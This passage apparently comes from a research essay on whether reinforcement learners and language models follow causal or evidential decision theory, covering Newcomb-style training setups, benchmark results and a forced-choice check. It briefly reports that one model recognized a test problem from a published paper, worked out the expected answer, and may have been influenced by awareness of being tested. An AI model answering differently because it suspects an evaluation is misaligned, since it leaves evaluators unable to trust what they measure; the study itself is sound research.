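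(M − K) / (n + 1),

so CDT recommends one box whenever M exceeds K, however many samples there are. Neal reaches a similar conclusion about a predictor that simulates people's thoughts. Someone who might be the simulation should take one box, by CDT as well as EDT.

If the agent is told which choice is final, a follower of CDT who cares about the final payout would take one box in every sample and both boxes at the end, so the forecast would be wrong. One solution is to make each sample a separate game, with a forecast based on the earlier games, and to have the agent care only about the money in the current game. Every game can then be described truthfully in the same way, but the experiment again relies on an agent that ignores later payouts.

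A frozen policy also keeps what it learned in earlier training. The Q-learner that used its last choice as input came to value one-boxing more highly whether the box was full or empty. Its estimates don't change after the freeze, so it takes one box in the single test, although nothing later depends on its choice. An observer could mistake this for EDT. To check, the experimenter can train a second agent with the same algorithm and payoffs but with the causal path closed throughout. If only the first agent takes one box, it probably does so because of the reward it used to get from later boxes.

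| Remedy | What it cuts | Cost in accuracy | Do CDT and EDT then differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the predictor and its record | The link from new choices to forecasts | Grows as the agent changes | Only if the agent doesn't know the forecast and its choice is still evidence of its earlier behavior |
| Fit the predictor on other agents | The link from the agent's choice to the record | Depends on how well the others' choices predict the agent's | Yes, if the agent thinks it is typical and doesn't know what the others chose |
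| Count only the current round | The link from later boxes to counted reward | None | Yes, if the agent can't see its record and its choice is strong enough evidence |
| Use a path-specific objective | The same link, but other later rewards still count | None | Under the same conditions |
| Use myopic training with approval | The same link, if the approval ignores later boxes | None | Under the same conditions |
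| Test a frozen agent once | Any effect of the final choice on a forecast | Depends on how randomly the agent chooses | Yes, if the agent knows that the choice is final but not its samples or probabilities |

### Putting the question to a language model in words

With a language model, an experimenter can describe a single choice and ask for an answer. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of such questions, DTBench, in 2024. It has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test understanding and have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example on whether to take one box, and have no correct answer.

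The 2024 study found that models that understood the theories better also tended to agree more with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Both understanding and agreement with EDT rose when a model used more computation to answer.

A model that gives EDT's answers may not be reasoning by EDT. Many of Mythos 5's written deliberations mention functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10.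 In one of these, it recognized the problem from a published paper and worked out which answer was expected. Anthropic adds that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answers.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, varied the strength of the evidence by telling nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, in a single prisoner's dilemma. Lewis regarded the prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often saying in its answers that it had no control over a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5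 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 7 of 10 answers, and never at 100%.

Some of these answers depended on the wording. Some models cooperated much less when the score measured difference instead of similarity, and three models cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

The score is also ambiguous. The models often treated it as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, but a few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of the model's choice. In Newcomb's terms, with a similarity of s, one-boxing is worth sM on both readings, while two-boxing is worth K on the first and (1 − s)M + K on the second. With M/K = 2, EDT recommends one-boxing above a score of 50% on the first reading and above 75% on the second, so two models that both follow EDT could give opposite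 answers at 60%.

A written question has no later round, so a model that answers "one box" isn't doing so to win a later prize within the test. It might still suspect that its developer will train later models on the answer, which would be another causal path. The answer shows what the model recommends for that wording, but not what the same model would learn to do for reward.

Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to one prompt, and 12 take one box. A policy-reading predictor fills the opaque box for each answer with probability 0.75. With M = 10 and K = 1, the one-boxing answers earn 7.5 on average, the two-boxing answers earn 8.5, and the average over all 16 is 7.75. Training that reinforces answers with above-average rewards therefore pushes the model toward two boxes, even if it argues well for taking one. Anthropic mentions similar arguments that reinforcement learning might favor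 CDT, because many algorithms select actions that cause high reward. Against the copy predictor in ten-round episodes, the same kind of training would push a model toward one box, even if it defends CDT in writing.

### A forced-choice check

An experimenter can check whether the causal path is closed by extending the earlier test with forced choices to the counted reward:

1. Freeze the agent's policy and save the state of the program.
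2. In one round, toss a coin after the program has filled the box, and make the agent take one box or both according to the result.
3. Let play continue, then compare the later forecasts and the counted reward after forced one-boxing with those after forced two-boxing.
4. Start again from the saved state and repeat the comparison, but withhold the forced choice from the predictor's record.

The policy has to stay frozen because otherwise the agent could learn from the forced round and choose differently later, and those later choices would also change the forecasts. The counted reward should cover everything that any part of training uses, including selection among agents.

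For example, suppose the agent takes one box with probability 0.7, the forecast is also 0.7, and the program uses exponential averaging with a refit weight of 0.1. Forced one-boxing raises the next forecast to 0.73 and forced two-boxing lowers it to 0.63. With M = 10, K = 1, γ = 0.9 and no fixed end, the later prizes are worth 4.74 by the earlier formula for exponential averaging, and one-boxing costs 1 today. The table gives the result of forced one-boxing minus that of forced two-boxing.

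| | Next forecast | Counted reward with γ = 0.9 | Counted reward with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice enters the record | +0.10 | +3.74 | −1 |
| Record withheld from the predictor | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A difference of −K in counted reward means one-boxing gains the agent nothing later. At γ = 0, the choice still changes the forecast, but the training doesn't count the resulting prizes. If forecasts still differed with the record withheld, the predictor would be getting information about the choice from another source, such as the agent's memory.

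The forecasts can be compared exactly, but actual rewards vary because the program fills boxes at random. Using the same random numbers after both forced choices removes much of this variation. In this example, with 100 such pairs, the estimated difference at γ = 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.5, small enough to distinguish +3.74 from −1. Watching what a trained agent does is less reliable, because a learner doesn't always pursue an incentive that its training reveals.

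Closing the path doesn't guarantee that the choice is still evidence about the box. To test that, the experimenter can compare forced choices with free ones. These are the average rewards in the frozen-agent test with five samples:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses | 8.93 | 2.07 |
| The coin decides | 5 | 6 |

When the agents choose for themselves, the one-boxers earn more because most of them have a policy that led the program to fill the box. When a coin flip determines the choice, each group contains both types of agent equally, so the two-boxers earn exactly K more. EDT relies on the first row and CDT on the second. Against the copy predictor with γ = 0.9, one-boxers would earn more in both rows.
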